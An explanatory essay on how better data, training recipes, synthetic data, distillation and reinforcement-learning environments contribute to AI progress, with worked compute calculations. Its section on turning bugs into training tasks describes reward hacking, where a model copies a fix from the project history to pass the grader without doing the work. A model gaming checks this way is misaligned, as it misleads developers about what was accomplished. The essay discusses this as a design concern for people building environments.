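At 10^19 FLOP, better data saved over three times as much compute as better recipes did. This supports Millidge's view, at least for small models and these benchmarks. Even the combined gain from data and recipes is far below the usual estimate of 3× a year.

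Patel and Han give several reasons why their experiment could understate the value of recipes. Many improvements were designed to make large training runs possible, by preventing the parameters from growing out of control or fitting longer texts into memory. They save little compute in a run of 10^19 FLOP, about a millionth of what some recent models use. All the models also used the same tokeniser (the program that splits text into tokens), so better tokenisers couldn't contribute. And the error bars don't fully reflect the difficulty of finding good settings for each recipe. Patel and Han mainly tuned the learning rate, and a recipe with badly chosen settings looks worse than it is.

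Patel and Han could also be understating the value of data, because they didn't study methods of generating synthetic data and the corpora contain no work commissioned from experts. Most of the corpora are selections from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

### The gain depends on the benchmark

The Pile, a collection of 22 sources that includes medical papers, patents, computer code and parliamentary debates, went against the trend and did much worse than the older OpenWebText. On these benchmarks, moving from OpenWebText to the Pile was equivalent to losing compute. Patel and Han weren't surprised, because most OLMES questions are the kind that ordinary English web pages help to answer. They expect the Pile to overtake OpenWebText in larger runs, simply because it contains more text.

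If their explanation is right, a benchmark on patent law or programming could reverse the order of the two corpora, and the exchange rate between data and compute fails the test of stability. They didn't run such a benchmark. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) provides better evidence that the rate varies with the task, because Mizrahi and colleagues chose data for particular benchmarks. Their method scores web documents by how closely they resemble example questions from a benchmark, then trains a model on the highest-scoring ones. Mizrahi and colleagues took the examples from the benchmarks' training sets and removed documents that overlapped with the test questions.

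Across more than 500 models, selecting training data for ten standard benchmarks reduced compute by a factor of 2.1 compared with DCLM-Baseline, a strong public corpus, and 4.7 compared with the unselected pool. These savings apply to the ten benchmarks that guided the selection, and selecting for them weakened the models' abilities elsewhere. When Mizrahi and colleagues selected for 39 other benchmarks instead, the models still matched or beat the existing corpora on the original ten. So some of what makes text useful carries over between tasks, but the size of the saving depends on which benchmarks guide the selection.

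### Why 12.0 times 3.7 isn't 15

If the two gains multiplied, a developer that adopted both the 2025 corpus and the 2025 recipe would need about 44 times less compute (12.0 × 3.7). The joint gain of 1.57× a year comes to only about 15× over six years. Patel and Han calculated that yearly rate directly from the 2019 and 2025 combinations of corpus and recipe, not by multiplying the separate gains. The 44 and 15 are calculated from their figures and don't appear in their write-up.

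Yet Patel and Han describe the gains from recipes and corpora as mostly independent. They took the scores from all 49 combinations of recipe and corpus at 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP and fitted a model in which each recipe and each corpus adds a fixed number of points. The model explained 88% of the variance in the scores.

Both results can be right, because gains that add in points multiply when converted to compute. Suppose the new corpus adds d points at a given budget, the new recipe adds m, and together they add d + m. Suppose ten times more compute adds s points, whatever the recipe and corpus. Then the corpus is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(d/s), the recipe by 10^(m/s), and both together by 10^((d + m)/s), which is the product of the two factors.

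But if s differs between combinations, the product is wrong even when the points add up perfectly. Suppose models with both improvements gain 40% more points from each tenfold increase in compute than models with only one. Their scores also fall faster as their budget shrinks, so they drop to the 2019 model's score after a cut by a factor of about 15, and the joint gain is 15 instead of 44. This gain would be scale-dependent, and the gap between it and the product would change with the budget.

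The share of progress credited to data also depends on the choice of reference. If Patel and Han measured both separate gains from the same starting point, the 2019 recipe on the 2019 corpus, then a developer that changes the corpus first cuts the compute needed by a factor of 12.0. That leaves 15/12.0, or about 1.25, for the recipe, so data accounts for nearly all of the progress. A developer that changes the recipe first gets a factor of 3.7, which leaves about 4 for the corpus, or about half of the progress. Patel and Han mention a "reference model or data corpus" when describing their method but don't specify which recipe they held fixed when they compared corpora, so these splits only illustrate how much the order can matter.

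Noise is a less likely explanation, because multiplying the low ends of the two separate ranges and compounding over six years still gives about 26, while the high end of the joint range gives about 20. But the ranges leave out errors from imperfect tuning, which could be large. The 88% figure is also weaker support for independence than it looks, because it describes all 49 combinations together, each trained only once, and the joint gain depends on just two of them.

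Gundlach and colleagues found a similar shortfall when combining changes to networks and training recipes. In both experiments, multiplying the separate gains overstates the joint gain by roughly a factor of three. Two experiments on tiny models don't establish a rule, but a forecaster who measures the gains from data and algorithms separately has no good reason to multiply them.

### How loss can hide the value of data

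Gundlach and colleagues came to a very different view of what drove progress, and data hardly features in it. They set out to explain the 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated. In the current version of their paper, the changes they examined add up to 3,360×, or about 2.1× a year, which breaks down as follows:

- The switch from LSTMs to Transformers contributes 352×.
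- A better balance between parameters and text, which Hoffmann and colleagues established in 2022, contributes 3.7×.
- All the other changes they counted contribute 2.6× together.

The two largest gains both grow with compute, so total progress over the period might be only about 20× at 10^16 FLOP. Developers therefore got most of the benefit by building larger models, long after the improvements were discovered. The total also depends on the fitted curves. It becomes 485× if the difference between the LSTM and Transformer exponents is 25% smaller, and 35,860× if it is 25% larger.

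None of this shows that data contributed little, because Gundlach and colleagues held the data fixed and so could not measure gains from improving it. They trained every model on C4, a filtered collection of web text, and measured loss on the same collection. They had a good reason to do this, since loss is a poor way to compare models trained on different kinds of text. A model trained on educational articles may do better on a science exam but have a higher loss on test text full of shopping pages and forum arguments.

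The 22,000-fold estimate has the same limitation because it is also based on how well models predict standard collections of text. Researchers could explain all of it without learning how much performance on exams or programming tasks has improved because of data.

Patel and Han found a small example of the conflict between loss and benchmark scores. At 10^19 FLOP, the recipe of GPT-NeoX, an open model, scored below GPT-2's on the benchmarks but had a lower loss on a corpus of educational web pages, so a study based on that loss would have ranked GPT-NeoX's recipe higher.

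For data, Gundlach and colleagues relied on a comparison of public corpora by Li and colleagues. Li and colleagues claimed a tenfold efficiency gain for their own corpus, DCLM-Baseline, but most older web corpora were within a factor of 3 of one another. Gundlach and colleagues therefore estimated that data contributed at most 3×, considered even that figure highly uncertain, and left it out of their total of 3,360×. They acknowledged that newer corpora could matter more and cited Patel and Han's experiment as a sign of this.

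The training cost of nanochat, a small open-source language model, provides a rough check. Nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks but costs $73 to train, while GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, suggests that this 600-fold saving might break down into 6× from cheaper hardware, 2.5× from running the hardware more efficiently, 5× from better algorithms and 8× from better data. Like Patel and Han, it ranks data ahead of algorithms. But the breakdown is a guess made to fit the total, so it shows only that a large role for data is consistent with the saving.

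*I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a reply to the essay, objects that Gundlach and colleagues tested only six innovations when the field has produced more than forty. It also compares three families of models on HellaSwag, a benchmark in which models choose the most sensible continuation of a passage. DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, reached the same scores as the Pythia and Cerebras-GPT models of 2023 with about a tenth of the compute. The commenter took this as evidence of a large gain that no published algorithm explains.

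The essay's answer is that the data could explain the difference. Gopher's training set had about 20 times as much text from books as the Pile, which the other two families trained on. DeepMind may also have used better training settings. The Pile's poor results in Patel and Han's experiment fit the data explanation, because that experiment controlled the training recipe. Comparisons of finished models from different companies can't separate the effects of recipe and corpus, because both change together.

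### Whether filtering still pays with more compute

Much of the progress in public corpora has come from filtering out text that seems unlikely to help. Filtering might become less valuable as models grow. A small model can retain little, so it does better when trained on only the most useful pages. A large model can retain more, and a strict filter leaves so few pages that it must train on them repeatedly, which causes the overfitting that Muennighoff and colleagues measured.

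In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024), Goyal and colleagues observed that existing methods ranked examples by quality and discarded those below a threshold, without considering how much compute the developer planned to use. They fitted separate scaling laws to data of different quality, using models that learn from images and captions, and used these laws to predict the best threshold for a given compute budget. They found that a looser filter was better for large budgets.

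Mizrahi and colleagues found the same trend for language models, even when no text was repeated. Keeping about the top 3% of the pool worked best at 10^20 FLOP, and they estimated that keeping the top 30% would work best at 10^23. The second figure is an extrapolation, since the models used to fit their scaling laws stopped at 10^22. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) reports a similar test in which a classifier selected the documents. It found no clear trend after allowing for noise in the results, and it suggests that Mizrahi and colleagues' extrapolation explains the disagreement.

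The most direct evidence comes from an experiment that used much more compute relative to data. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions of it. The loosest filter required a few common English words in each document and kept 50.4% of the tokens. The strictest followed the full DCLM-Baseline procedure and kept 2.1%. They trained models of different sizes on each version for as long as it helped, or until they ran out of compute, and measured the loss on three other collections of fairly clean text.

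The unfiltered sample gave the worst results when compute was low, but with enough compute, models of 330 million parameters or more did better on it than on any filtered version. For a model of 15 million parameters, results on the unfiltered sample showed no sign of catching up with those on most of the filtered versions.

Mohri and colleagues then added junk text to the sample. Documents made of random strings did little harm to large models. Extra web pages with their words in random order helped models that were large enough and trained for long enough. A page on France with its words shuffled still shows that "France" and "Paris" occur together.

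In this setting, the compute multiplier from filtering shrinks as the compute budget grows. At some budget it falls to 1, meaning that filtering saves no compute, and at larger budgets filtering makes results worse. If training on the filtered corpus levels off at a higher loss than training on the raw one, no amount of extra compute can make up the difference, at least with the same training method.

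It is unclear how soon this will matter in practice. From experiments with samples of up to 10 billion tokens, Mohri and colleagues predict that their full Common Crawl pool of 240 trillion tokens would beat RefinedWeb, a moderately strict filter, at about 10^30 FLOP. That is 20 times the compute that Villalobos and colleagues projected for training runs in 2028, and the prediction extrapolates to a pool 24,000 times larger than the biggest sample. Developers could also find better filters before then, or use one that loosens as training proceeds. Mohri and colleagues also note that unfiltered text could do real damage if it looks reliable but is wrong, though they didn't find much text like this in Common Crawl.

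Gains from network design may instead grow with scale. Gundlach and colleagues treat mixture-of-experts designs as a constant 2× gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two later studies in which the gain grows with compute, with estimates of 7× at 10^22 FLOP in one and 20× at 10^20 in the other. If filtering loses value with scale while designs like these gain it, Patel and Han's ratio of 12.0 to 3.7 could shrink or reverse in the largest training runs. Nobody has repeated their experiment at a scale large enough to test this.

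Compute can reproduce some of the gains from better data selection. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt has pointed out that many past improvements in training corpora look like work that automated researchers could do by training models on different selections and comparing the results. This search reuses the same archive of text, so it doesn't require new text. But the best possible selection from that archive sets a limit. To go past it with the same training methods, a developer has to add text from outside the archive.

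## When compute is used to make data

A developer that has used the best text in its archive can have a model write more. This should be the easiest kind of data to convert into effective compute, because the developer makes it with compute and can measure how much it used. Two laboratories with equal compute can both spend that amount, as reproducibility requires. The difficulty is whether a model can learn anything from the new text that wasn't already in the archive or in the model that wrote it.

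Developers have four main methods: rewriting existing text, distillation, generating many attempts and keeping those that pass a check, and self-play.

### Rewriting existing text

Rewriting starts from web pages and a model that can follow instructions. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, used a 7-billion-parameter model to turn pages from Common Crawl into clear prose like Wikipedia's, or into questions and answers. For comparison, they had it write textbook chapters from keywords alone. They trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters and measured their loss on separate English text.

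| Training text | Result compared with web pages alone |
|---|---|
| Rewritten pages only | No faster |
| One-third rewritten pages, two-thirds web pages | Same loss 5 to 10 times faster, at larger data budgets |
| Textbooks only | Notably higher loss |
| One-third textbooks, two-thirds web pages | Lower loss after about 20 billion tokens |
| Two-thirds textbooks, one-third web pages | Higher loss |

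A rewritten page contains no facts beyond those in the source and those the rewriting model had already learned. Most of the gain must therefore come from training on familiar material in a cleaner or different form. Rewritten text helps only when mixed with original pages, perhaps because its vocabulary is slightly narrower than the web's and the originals restore the variety. The best share of rewritten text was around 30%.

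Using a better model to do the rewriting hardly helped in a test that trained small models on 5 billion tokens. An 8-billion-parameter model produced more useful text than a 3-billion-parameter one, but a 70-billion-parameter model did no better than the 8-billion one, despite using roughly nine times as much compute per token. The largest model's Wikipedia-style prose was consistently worse.

The speed-up of 5 to 10 times may also overlap with the gains from filtering, because Kang and colleagues compared their mixtures with unfiltered web pages. A developer that already filters its text might gain less.

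Text rewritten in several styles seems to keep improving a model for longer than text rewritten in one. *Spend 80% of Your LLM Compute on Data, Not Training* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, describes a project called BeyondWeb, in which a model trained on 23.2 billion tokens of rewritten text matched one trained on 180 billion tokens of ordinary web text. A single style, such as questions and answers, stopped helping early, but a varied mix kept improving results over longer training.

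### Distillation and the cost of the teacher

In ordinary pretraining, a model learns only from the token that came next. In distillation, a student model can learn from the probabilities a teacher model gives to every possible next token. After "the doctor picked up the", the text may continue with "phone", but the teacher also gives some probability to "chart" and almost none to "giraffe". The student gets more information from each token, and the extra information comes from the teacher's training.

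Anson Ho uses DistilBERT, from 2019, as an early example of distillation in his review for Epoch AI. It kept 97% of the capability of BERT, a Google language model, with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. Because BERT had to be trained first, the two models together took 103% of BERT's compute. Distillation cut the compute needed by a factor of more than 30 only if BERT's training is left out.

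Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, divide the cost into three parts. With the usual approximations, the total is

6 × N_S × D_S + 2 × N_T × D_S + 6 × N_T × D_T

N_S and N_T are the parameter counts of the student and the teacher, and D_S and D_T are the numbers of tokens they train on. The terms are the compute used to train the student, to run the teacher to get its predictions, and to train the teacher.

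Suppose a teacher model with 10 billion parameters has trained on 200 billion tokens, and a student model with 1 billion parameters learns from the teacher's predictions on another 100 billion.

| What the developer counts | Compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the student's training |
|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 6 × 10^20 | 1× |
| Training the student and running the teacher | 2.6 × 10^21 | 4.3× |
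| Training both models, with the teacher's predictions already stored | 1.26 × 10^22 | 21× |
| Everything | 1.46 × 10^22 | 24× |

If ordinary training would have needed 3 × 10^21 FLOP to make an equally good small model, the compute-equivalent gain from distillation is 5 using the first row and about 0.2 using the last.

Busbridge and colleagues compared distillation with ordinary training, using models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. When they counted the compute used to train the teacher, ordinary training always gave the lower loss for a student of a given size. Distillation was more efficient only if the teacher already existed or had other uses, and only up to a certain amount of student training. A stronger teacher helped only up to a point, beyond which it was too hard to imitate and the student did worse.

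Distillation is now routine. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba used it to train six of its smaller Qwen3 models, with teachers of 32 billion and 235 billion parameters. The students first learned from answers the teachers had written. They then wrote their own answers, and training moved their token probabilities towards the teacher's. This second stage, called on-policy distillation, trains students in the situations their own mistakes lead to. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* notes that students trained only on a teacher's answers don't get this training. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) lists MiMo and GLM-5 as other recent models that used the method.

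Maginative's *Thinking Machines Claims 30x Cost Cut for Training AI Models* reports that a model reached 70% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, with 1,800 GPU-hours of on-policy distillation, compared with 17,920 for reinforcement learning. This tenfold saving applies to the last stage of training a small model and excludes the compute used to train the teacher. That exclusion is reasonable for a company that already has the teacher and can spread that compute over six students, but it is misleading in an estimate of how much compute the whole field needs to reach a given capability.

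Ho points out that researchers usually count only the small model's compute, so their estimates of software progress can include gains from distillation. The problem is worse when the teacher model belongs to another company. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax illicitly trained on its models' outputs. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, notes that smaller companies can multiply their compute severalfold in this way. On a chart of capability against compute, the resulting models look like the product of better software because the chart omits the competitor's compute.

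Students sometimes outperform their teachers, as Busbridge and colleagues found in some of their runs. In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026), a student with 0.6 billion parameters scored higher than its 8-billion-parameter teacher, which scored 64.5%, on Knights and Knaves, a set of logic puzzles about who is lying. But the puzzles are a narrow task, and the teacher was far from the frontier. A laboratory that distils its best model usually gets a cheaper model of similar ability. Ho thinks distillation probably matters less for frontier models, though he sees some chance that OpenAI's o3 was partly distilled from GPT-4.5.

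A model that needs less compute to run could still speed up automated research, because a laboratory with a fixed number of chips could run more copies of it. Forecasters should count this gain in the efficiency of running models separately from gains in the efficiency of training them.

### Keeping the attempts that pass a check

To go beyond an existing teacher, a developer needs a way to tell good outputs from bad ones. In the simplest version, a model writes many solutions to a problem, a program checks them, and the correct ones become training data. *Spend 80% of Your LLM Compute on Data, Not Training* points out that reinforcement learning with checkable answers does much the same thing during training. Its example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% after about 100,000 GPU-hours of generating and checking attempts.

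The model writes the solutions, and the check adds new information by showing which are right. A verdict of right or wrong carries at most one bit of information, when the model succeeds half the time. If the model succeeds 1% of the time, a verdict carries 0.08 bits on average, and each correct solution takes an average of 100 attempts. At a success rate of one in a million, each takes an average of a million attempts. Compute can therefore replace an expert's worked solution, but the amount needed rises steeply with difficulty. If the model never succeeds, no amount of compute is enough unless practice on easier problems first improves its chances.

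The method also needs a supply of suitable problems and a way to reject wrong answers. Mathematics and programming meet both needs better than most subjects do.

### Self-play

Self-play removes the need for a stock of problems, because the model's opponent is a copy of itself. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, started with the rules of a game and a learning algorithm, and saw no human games. Its training repeated a short cycle:

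1. The network plays against itself, using a search through possible continuations to choose better moves than it would pick at first glance.
2. The rules determine who won.
3. Training adjusts the network to predict the moves the search chose and the result of the game.
4. The improved network plays the next games.

In self-play, new information comes from the search and the rules of the game. Because both sides improve together, each wins about as often as it loses, so the games stay close to the difficulty at which results are most informative. AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours of training, though on many chips.

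Self-play comes closest to meeting the reproducibility condition, since any developer with the rules and enough compute can repeat it. But it requires rules that are complete and take little compute to run. Unlike a chess program, which reproduces the game exactly, a driving simulator only approximates a real road. In a case study cited by Transformer, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe how self-driving cars followed a similar development path to AlphaZero but took decades, because safety and practical constraints limited how quickly each iteration could learn.

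### How much compute developers spend on data

Large AI companies don't publish how much of their compute goes into making data. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used about $5 billion of compute for research and development in 2024, with only about 10% going into the final training runs of released models. The other 90% covered scaling experiments and basic research as well as making synthetic data. According to guesses reported by Transformer, generating data takes around 20% of compute, which would mean billions of dollars a year at each leading company. Any such figure depends on whether the company counts reinforcement learning as making data.

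Smaller developers have published more. Arcee AI, an American company, trained its Trinity models on 17 trillion tokens, of which about 8 trillion were synthetic, mostly rewritten web pages. Generating the synthetic tokens took more than a million GPU-hours. SYNTH, a project that generated 75 billion tokens from 50,000 Wikipedia articles, used about 95% of its compute to make data and 5% for training.

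*Spend 80% of Your LLM Compute on Data, Not Training* calculates how much compute a developer can spend on better data without using more in total. If the data cuts the training compute needed by a factor of m, the developer can spend up to 1 − 1/m of its original compute budget on it. The article finds m between 6 and 9 in several projects, which gives shares of 83% to 89%, and recommends spending 80%.

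But this is a break-even point, and a developer near it gains very little. If m is 6 and 80% of the budget is spent on data, the remaining 20% is equivalent to 120% of the original budget, so a compute-equivalent gain of 6 shrinks to 1.2. The formula also doesn't show that large gains require spending this much on data. FineWeb-Edu, a filtered collection of educational web pages that the article uses as an example, had a multiplier of about 8. The whole project took 80,000 GPU-hours, or 1.6% of a training run of 5 million GPU-hours.

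The article's better argument for heavy spending is that a dataset can be used to train several generations of models, which spreads its cost across them, just as the cost of a teacher can be spread across several students. A forecaster then has to decide how much of the dataset's cost to assign to each model.

### Whether processing data can add information

One objection applies to all four methods. In information theory, applying a fixed procedure to data cannot add information:

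H(f(X)) ≤ H(X)

H is Shannon entropy, roughly the average number of bits needed to record the data, and f is any procedure that always gives the same output for the same input. Generating synthetic text is such a procedure, because even the model's random choices come from a program that expands a short seed into a long string of random-looking numbers. The text therefore contains no information beyond that in the original data, the model and the seed. By this reasoning, a checking program doesn't add any information either.

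In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) reply that the theorem is correct but doesn't account for limits on a learner's compute. A learner with unlimited compute could work out every good chess opening from the rules, so a record of AlphaZero's games would give it no new information. A learner with limited compute can't do this, so it can learn a great deal from the games. The rules of chess and AlphaZero's learning algorithm are simple to describe, yet the trained network stores megabytes of information.

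They divide what such a learner finds in data into the structure it can learn, which they call epiplexity, and the part it can't predict with the compute it has, which is noise to that learner. A rough measure of epiplexity is the area between a model's loss curve during training and its final loss. Data that a model masters at once scores low, as does data on which it never improves.

To test the idea, they generated data with cellular automata, simple programs that repeatedly update a row of cells using a rule that sets each cell's next state from its current state and its neighbours'. They ran three rules for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells, then trained language models to predict the final row from the first.

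- Rule 15 produces a regular pattern. The model learned it quickly, and there was little to learn.
- Rule 30 produces something close to noise, and the model made no progress.
- Rule 54 produces complicated but partly predictable behaviour. The model kept improving as it used more compute.

All three programs are tiny and take the same compute to run, but only rule 54 produced much that was worth learning. The compute spent on making data is therefore a poor guide to the data's value, and a forecaster can't use it to convert synthetic data into effective compute.

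A model can even learn to do something that the process behind its data never did. Finzi and colleagues take an example from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. The writer of a murder mystery can pick the murderer first and invent the clues afterwards, but a model that predicts the name on the last page has to infer the murderer from the clues. This inference can take a lot of compute. When Finzi and colleagues hid part of the starting row in a shorter run of rule 30, the compute needed to learn the task grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells.

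They also warn that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee that what a model learns will be useful for a particular task. Their reply only covers things that follow from what the developer already has, so it doesn't help with a wide gap in coverage, such as the unrecorded factory machine.

### Model collapse

Even if one round of synthetic data helps, many rounds might not. When each model learns from text generated by the previous one, errors can build up and rare material can disappear, a decline researchers call model collapse.

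The outcome depends on whether synthetic data replaces the human data or adds to it. Suppose a researcher measures the heights of 100 people, fits a bell curve to them by the standard method, and draws 100 artificial heights from the curve. On average, the fitted curve's variance (a measure of spread) is 1% too small. If the artificial heights replace the real ones and the researcher repeats the process, the losses compound. After 100 rounds, the expected variance is 37% of the original. After 500, it is below 1%, and the artificial heights are all close together.

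Suppose the researcher keeps all the earlier heights and adds 100 artificial ones each round. The new heights make up a shrinking share of the total, so the expected loss in round t is only about 1%/t². These losses add up to no more than about 1.6%, however many rounds there are.

Language models are far more complicated, and experiments on them have given conflicting results. Kang and colleagues discuss work by Dohmatob and colleagues, who found signs of collapse in a small model when as little as 1% of its training data was synthetic. Kang and colleagues saw no such damage from rewritten pages in their own models. Their fitted curves suggest that, given unlimited data and parameters, most mixtures containing synthetic text would reach a lower loss than web pages alone. Textbook-style synthetic text did produce the pattern that the theory predicts. One plausible reason is that a rewritten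 page stays close to something a person wrote, whereas a textbook chapter generated from a keyword depends almost entirely on the model.

Kang and colleagues studied only one round of training on synthetic data, so a slow decline over several generations remains possible. Developers can guard against it by mixing in human data, using several different teachers, removing duplicates and filtering strictly for quality, according to *Lecture 7* of the RLHF Book, an online textbook on training with human feedback. The lecture cites studies by Gerstgrasser and colleagues and by Feng and colleagues as evidence that developers can use synthetic data at scale without catastrophic losses.

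### Going beyond the best human data

Avoiding collapse only keeps data from getting worse. To keep improving it, developers eventually have to produce data better than any that people have produced. They reach that point at the human-quality ceiling Davidson describes in his essay for Forethought.

Below the ceiling, developers can draw on existing expert work and knowledge in several ways. They can filter out text that is far below expert level and use rewriting to produce more text close to that level. They also pay for expertise that nobody has written down. OpenAI has reportedly hired former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations, and Scale AI has moved from crowdsourced work towards credentialed experts. The startup Mechanize turns existing software into training tasks in which a model has to reproduce what human engineers built.

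Above the ceiling, developers have no experts to hire and no finished products to copy. Davidson expects AI systems to pass it partly by thinking for longer. A model that works on a problem for hours may produce a better solution than any in its training data. The next model, trained on such solutions, learns to produce similar ones more quickly and can then spend hours on harder problems. But this uses a lot of compute, which is scarce when the laboratory also needs it for experiments.

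He therefore expects progress to slow when data quality passes the ceiling, though perhaps not by much. In many fields, data has been getting closer to the ceiling for some time. He finds it plausible that software progress in those fields hasn't slowed, in which case the effect is probably small. Whether this effect could stop progress from accelerating depends on the rest of the feedback loop.

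In some fields, training data is already better than anything people could have written themselves, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. A computer can multiply two large prime numbers in an instant, but may take years to recover them from the product. Similarly, a developer who doesn't know how to make a program faster can ask a model for faster versions, test whether each one gives the right results, and time it. If a correct version is faster than any an engineer has written, it can be used as training data.

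Other kinds of work have no such test. If a model spent a week choosing a research programme or planning a company's next decade, a developer would have no quick way to tell whether its plan was better than an expert's. According to Transformer, sceptics see a catch-22, because models don't understand messy real-world settings well enough to generate realistic data about them, and won't until they have been trained on such data.

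## Reinforcement-learning environments and the limits of training on a fixed set of tasks

When a task has no ready-made test, a developer can sometimes build one as part of an RL environment. Training in an environment takes compute, but building the environment still takes a lot of human work. Environments can therefore be counted as effective compute only if more training can make up for having fewer tasks, or if AI can build new environments.

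### From a bug to a training task

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment startups and AI developers for Epoch AI's newsletter. One of the commonest environments they describe is a piece of software with a known bug. Suppose a calendar program once miscounted the days in leap years, and its programmers fixed it. A builder could turn the episode into a task in four steps:

1. Copy the code as it stood just before the fix into a container, which is an isolated computing environment with the tools needed to run the program.
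2. Write a prompt asking the model to fix the bug.
3. Write a grader that runs the program's tests. Those that failed because of the bug must now pass, and those that passed before must still pass.
4. Have models attempt the task many times, and check the high-scoring attempts for cheating.

After the last step, the builder often has to return to the earlier ones. For example, a model may copy the corrected code from the project's history. Researchers call this reward hacking, meaning that the attempt scores well although the model hasn't done the work. Interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important sign of quality. If no model ever passes, the builder may also ask another expert to try the task without seeing the answer, to check that it can be solved.

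Other environments imitate Excel, Airbnb or a Bloomberg terminal. One imitation spreadsheet program can support hundreds of tasks, whereas a coding environment often contains only one task.

In a training step, the model attempts the same task several times. A common method called GRPO compares each attempt's score with the group's average. If 4 out of 16 attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so each pass is 0.75 above it and each failure is 0.25 below. Training makes the tokens in the passing attempts more likely and those in the failing attempts less likely. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the task.

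### How much a pass or a fail can teach

If the model passes with probability p, one verdict carries this many bits on average:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The table gives this figure for several pass rates, along with the chance that a group of independent attempts includes both a pass and a failure.

| Pass rate | Bits per attempt | Chance of a mixed group, 16 attempts | Chance of a mixed group, 64 attempts |
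|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 30% or 70% | 0.88 | 99.7% | over 99.9% |
| 10% or 90% | 0.47 | 81% | 99.9% |
| 2% or 98% | 0.14 | 28% | 73% |
| 1% or 99% | 0.08 | 15% | 47% |
| 0.1% or 99.9% | 0.01 | 1.6% | 6% |
| 0% or 100% | 0 | 0% | 0% |

This explains why several interviewees gave Barber and Denain the rule of thumb that a model should pass a new task at least 2% or 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested also including some tasks that the model can't yet do, since it may learn to do them by practicing on easier ones, and dropping a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time.

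Even at best, grading an attempt at a task provides little information for the compute the attempt uses. *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025) puts the average attempt at a frontier task at around 100,000 tokens. A pass-or-fail grade therefore provides at most one bit per 100,000 tokens, though a grader that awards partial marks can provide more.

A fixed set of tasks also becomes less informative as the model improves. The model masters the easy tasks and may never solve the hardest ones, so a growing share of compute goes to attempts with predictable results.

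### A performance curve with a ceiling

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, measured what happens when a developer keeps adding RL compute. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly to train a model with 8 billion parameters on a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems. They held back 1,000 of the problems for testing and went over the rest repeatedly. The pass rate on the held-back problems followed this curve:

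R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

- C is RL compute, and R(C) is the pass rate after using that much.
- R₀ is the pass rate at the start.
- A is the ceiling, which the pass rate approaches but never reaches.
- C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain.
- B sets how steeply the curve rises around that point.

In the longest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the results up to 100,000. The best recipe had a ceiling of 0.61 in the main comparison, and repeated runs suggested an error of about ±0.02.

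A change that only lowers C_mid is equivalent to a fixed multiple of compute. If it halves C_mid, the old method always needs twice the compute to match the new one. A change in B is also equivalent to a finite multiple, but that multiple varies with scale. For example, Khatri and colleagues fitted curves with the same ceiling for two loss functions and got B = 2.01 for the better one and 1.77 for the other. Setting the curves equal shows that the better function's compute multiplier grows as C^(2.01/1.77 − 1), or about C^0.14, which is a 37% increase for every tenfold increase in compute.

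Raising the ceiling, A, has a different effect. In one experiment, using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised A from 0.52 to 0.61. To see how this affects the exchange rate, suppose both versions start at 0.30, with the same C_mid and B = 2.

| Pass rate to reach | Compute the old version needs, relative to the new one |
|---|---|
| 0.40 | 1.3× |
| 0.50 | 2.3× |
| 0.51 | 3.2× |
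| 0.519 | 9.5× |
| 0.52 or more | no amount is enough |

The compute-equivalent gain could be almost any number above 1, depending on the pass rate at which a researcher measures it, and it is undefined at pass rates above the old ceiling.

### Which changes raise the ceiling

Khatri and colleagues tried many changes one at a time, then combined the best and removed each in turn.

| Change | Effect |
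|---|---|
| Writing new attempts while the model is still updating | Faster, with a similar ceiling |
| Different ways of normalising the scores | Little effect |
| More precise arithmetic | Higher ceiling when added alone, but little difference within the combined recipe for the 8-billion-parameter model |
| A better loss function | Higher ceiling when added alone, but mainly faster within the combined recipe |
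| Dropping problems after the model passes 90% of the time | Higher ceiling when added alone |
| Longer attempts, or more problems per training step | Slower at first, with a higher ceiling |
| A larger model | Higher ceiling |

Two of these changes had a smaller effect within the combined recipe than alone, so the ceiling measured with one recipe can be a poor predictor of the ceiling with another. In their summary, Khatri and colleagues also list the choice and order of problems among the factors that mainly affect speed, although dropping easy problems raised the ceiling in their separate test.

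A ceiling in this curve limits only one way of using compute. The larger model passed the smaller one's performance with a sixth of the RL compute, although its pretraining must have used more compute. A developer who reaches a ceiling can therefore sometimes get past it by putting more compute into pretraining or longer attempts, much as a developer short of text can change the training recipe.

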